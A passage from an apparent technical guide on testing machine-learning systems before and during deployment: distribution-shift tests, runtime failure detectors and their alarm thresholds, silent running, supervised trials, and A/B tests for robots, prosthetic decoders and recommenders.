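If the two sources are the same, a classifier trained to tell them apart should be about 50% accurate. With 400 independent test examples, accuracy above 55% is unlikely to be chance. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so the team should put each run entirely in either the training set or the test set. It can also repeat the comparison on two ordinary recording sessions to see how much difference is normal.

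The accuracy measures how easy it is to tell the sources apart, which may have little to do with performance. A new poster on the wall could raise it to 100% and do no harm, while a rare danger may barely raise it at all. If 1% of live inputs are completely new and the rest are unchanged, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and the team would need nearly 80,000 test examples to reliably distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance.

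The test also misses changes in the correct output for a given input. If a prosthesis wearer starts using the same muscle signal for a different grip, the inputs look the same but the decoder's output is wrong.

### Detect failures during use

A failure detector checks each run as it happens. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a common design, in which a program scores how unusual the last few observations and actions are and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold based on successful runs.

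The threshold should depend on the highest score in each successful run. If it is set so that 1% of individual scores in successful runs exceed it, and the scores are independent, a successful run with 100 scores has a 63% chance of a false alarm. With 99 successful runs, the team can instead take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these. A new successful run then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. This controls only false alarms, so the team still needs some failed runs to estimate how many failures the detector misses.

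Different detectors suit different failures. Sentinel, described in *JEPA Policy* (2026), checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. An arm that never starts moving may still have consistent plans, so probably only the progress check would detect the failure. As a by-product of training, the policy in *JEPA Policy* predicts a summary of a future camera image, and a large difference between this prediction and the image that arrives can serve as a warning. *SAFE* (2025) and *SAFECAST* (2026) address failure detection for vision-language-action models.

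An alarm is useful only if a safe response is possible. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for help, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to.

### Release in stages

In silent running, the new model receives live inputs and the team logs its outputs while the old system stays in control. This can reveal changed lighting, missing sensor data, slow computation and how often the two systems disagree. It is still offline evaluation because the new model's outputs don't affect what happens next. If policy C ran silently while the demonstrator drove, it would again look better than D. For a recommender, reweighting the logged data may give a better estimate if the old system chooses partly at random.

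Supervised trials put the new model in control while someone stands ready to stop it. They are the first stage that exposes the model to the results of its own mistakes on the real system. The team should count each intervention as a failure, or at least report it separately, since nobody knows how the run would have ended without it.

People also need time to practise with a new decoder. The team can plot performance by session and wait for it to level off before starting the main comparison. If each person tries two decoders, half the people should start with each one, because aiming habits from the first can carry over to the second. A short trial cannot show how someone will use the device after several months, and people may be more careful when watched.

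A team also can't learn much about rare accidents from small trials. After 100 independent runs without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The team would need about 3,000 such runs to lower that limit to 0.1%.

The last stage is a randomised comparison with the old system, which for a recommender is an A/B test. The team should usually randomise by user rather than by visit, so that each person has time to adapt to one version. It should also choose the main outcome and the length of the test in advance. Detecting a rise in the share of users who buy something from 2.0% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 users per version, by the same formula as for robots.

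An A/B test can give the wrong answer if the two versions affect each other. If both retrain on a shared log, the old version learns from the new one's recommendations, and the difference between them may shrink. A small trial also cannot show what happens when everyone has the new version. A few cautious self-driving cars may have little effect on traffic, but thousands could slow it down and change how other people drive.

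Some effects appear only after the test ends. For example, users may click on new recommendations out of curiosity and lose interest after a month. The team can keep a small random group on the old version after release to continue the comparison. Each release also adds another pair of offline and live results to the calibration set. Wang and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly, because a metric that distinguishes between today's models may not work for later ones.
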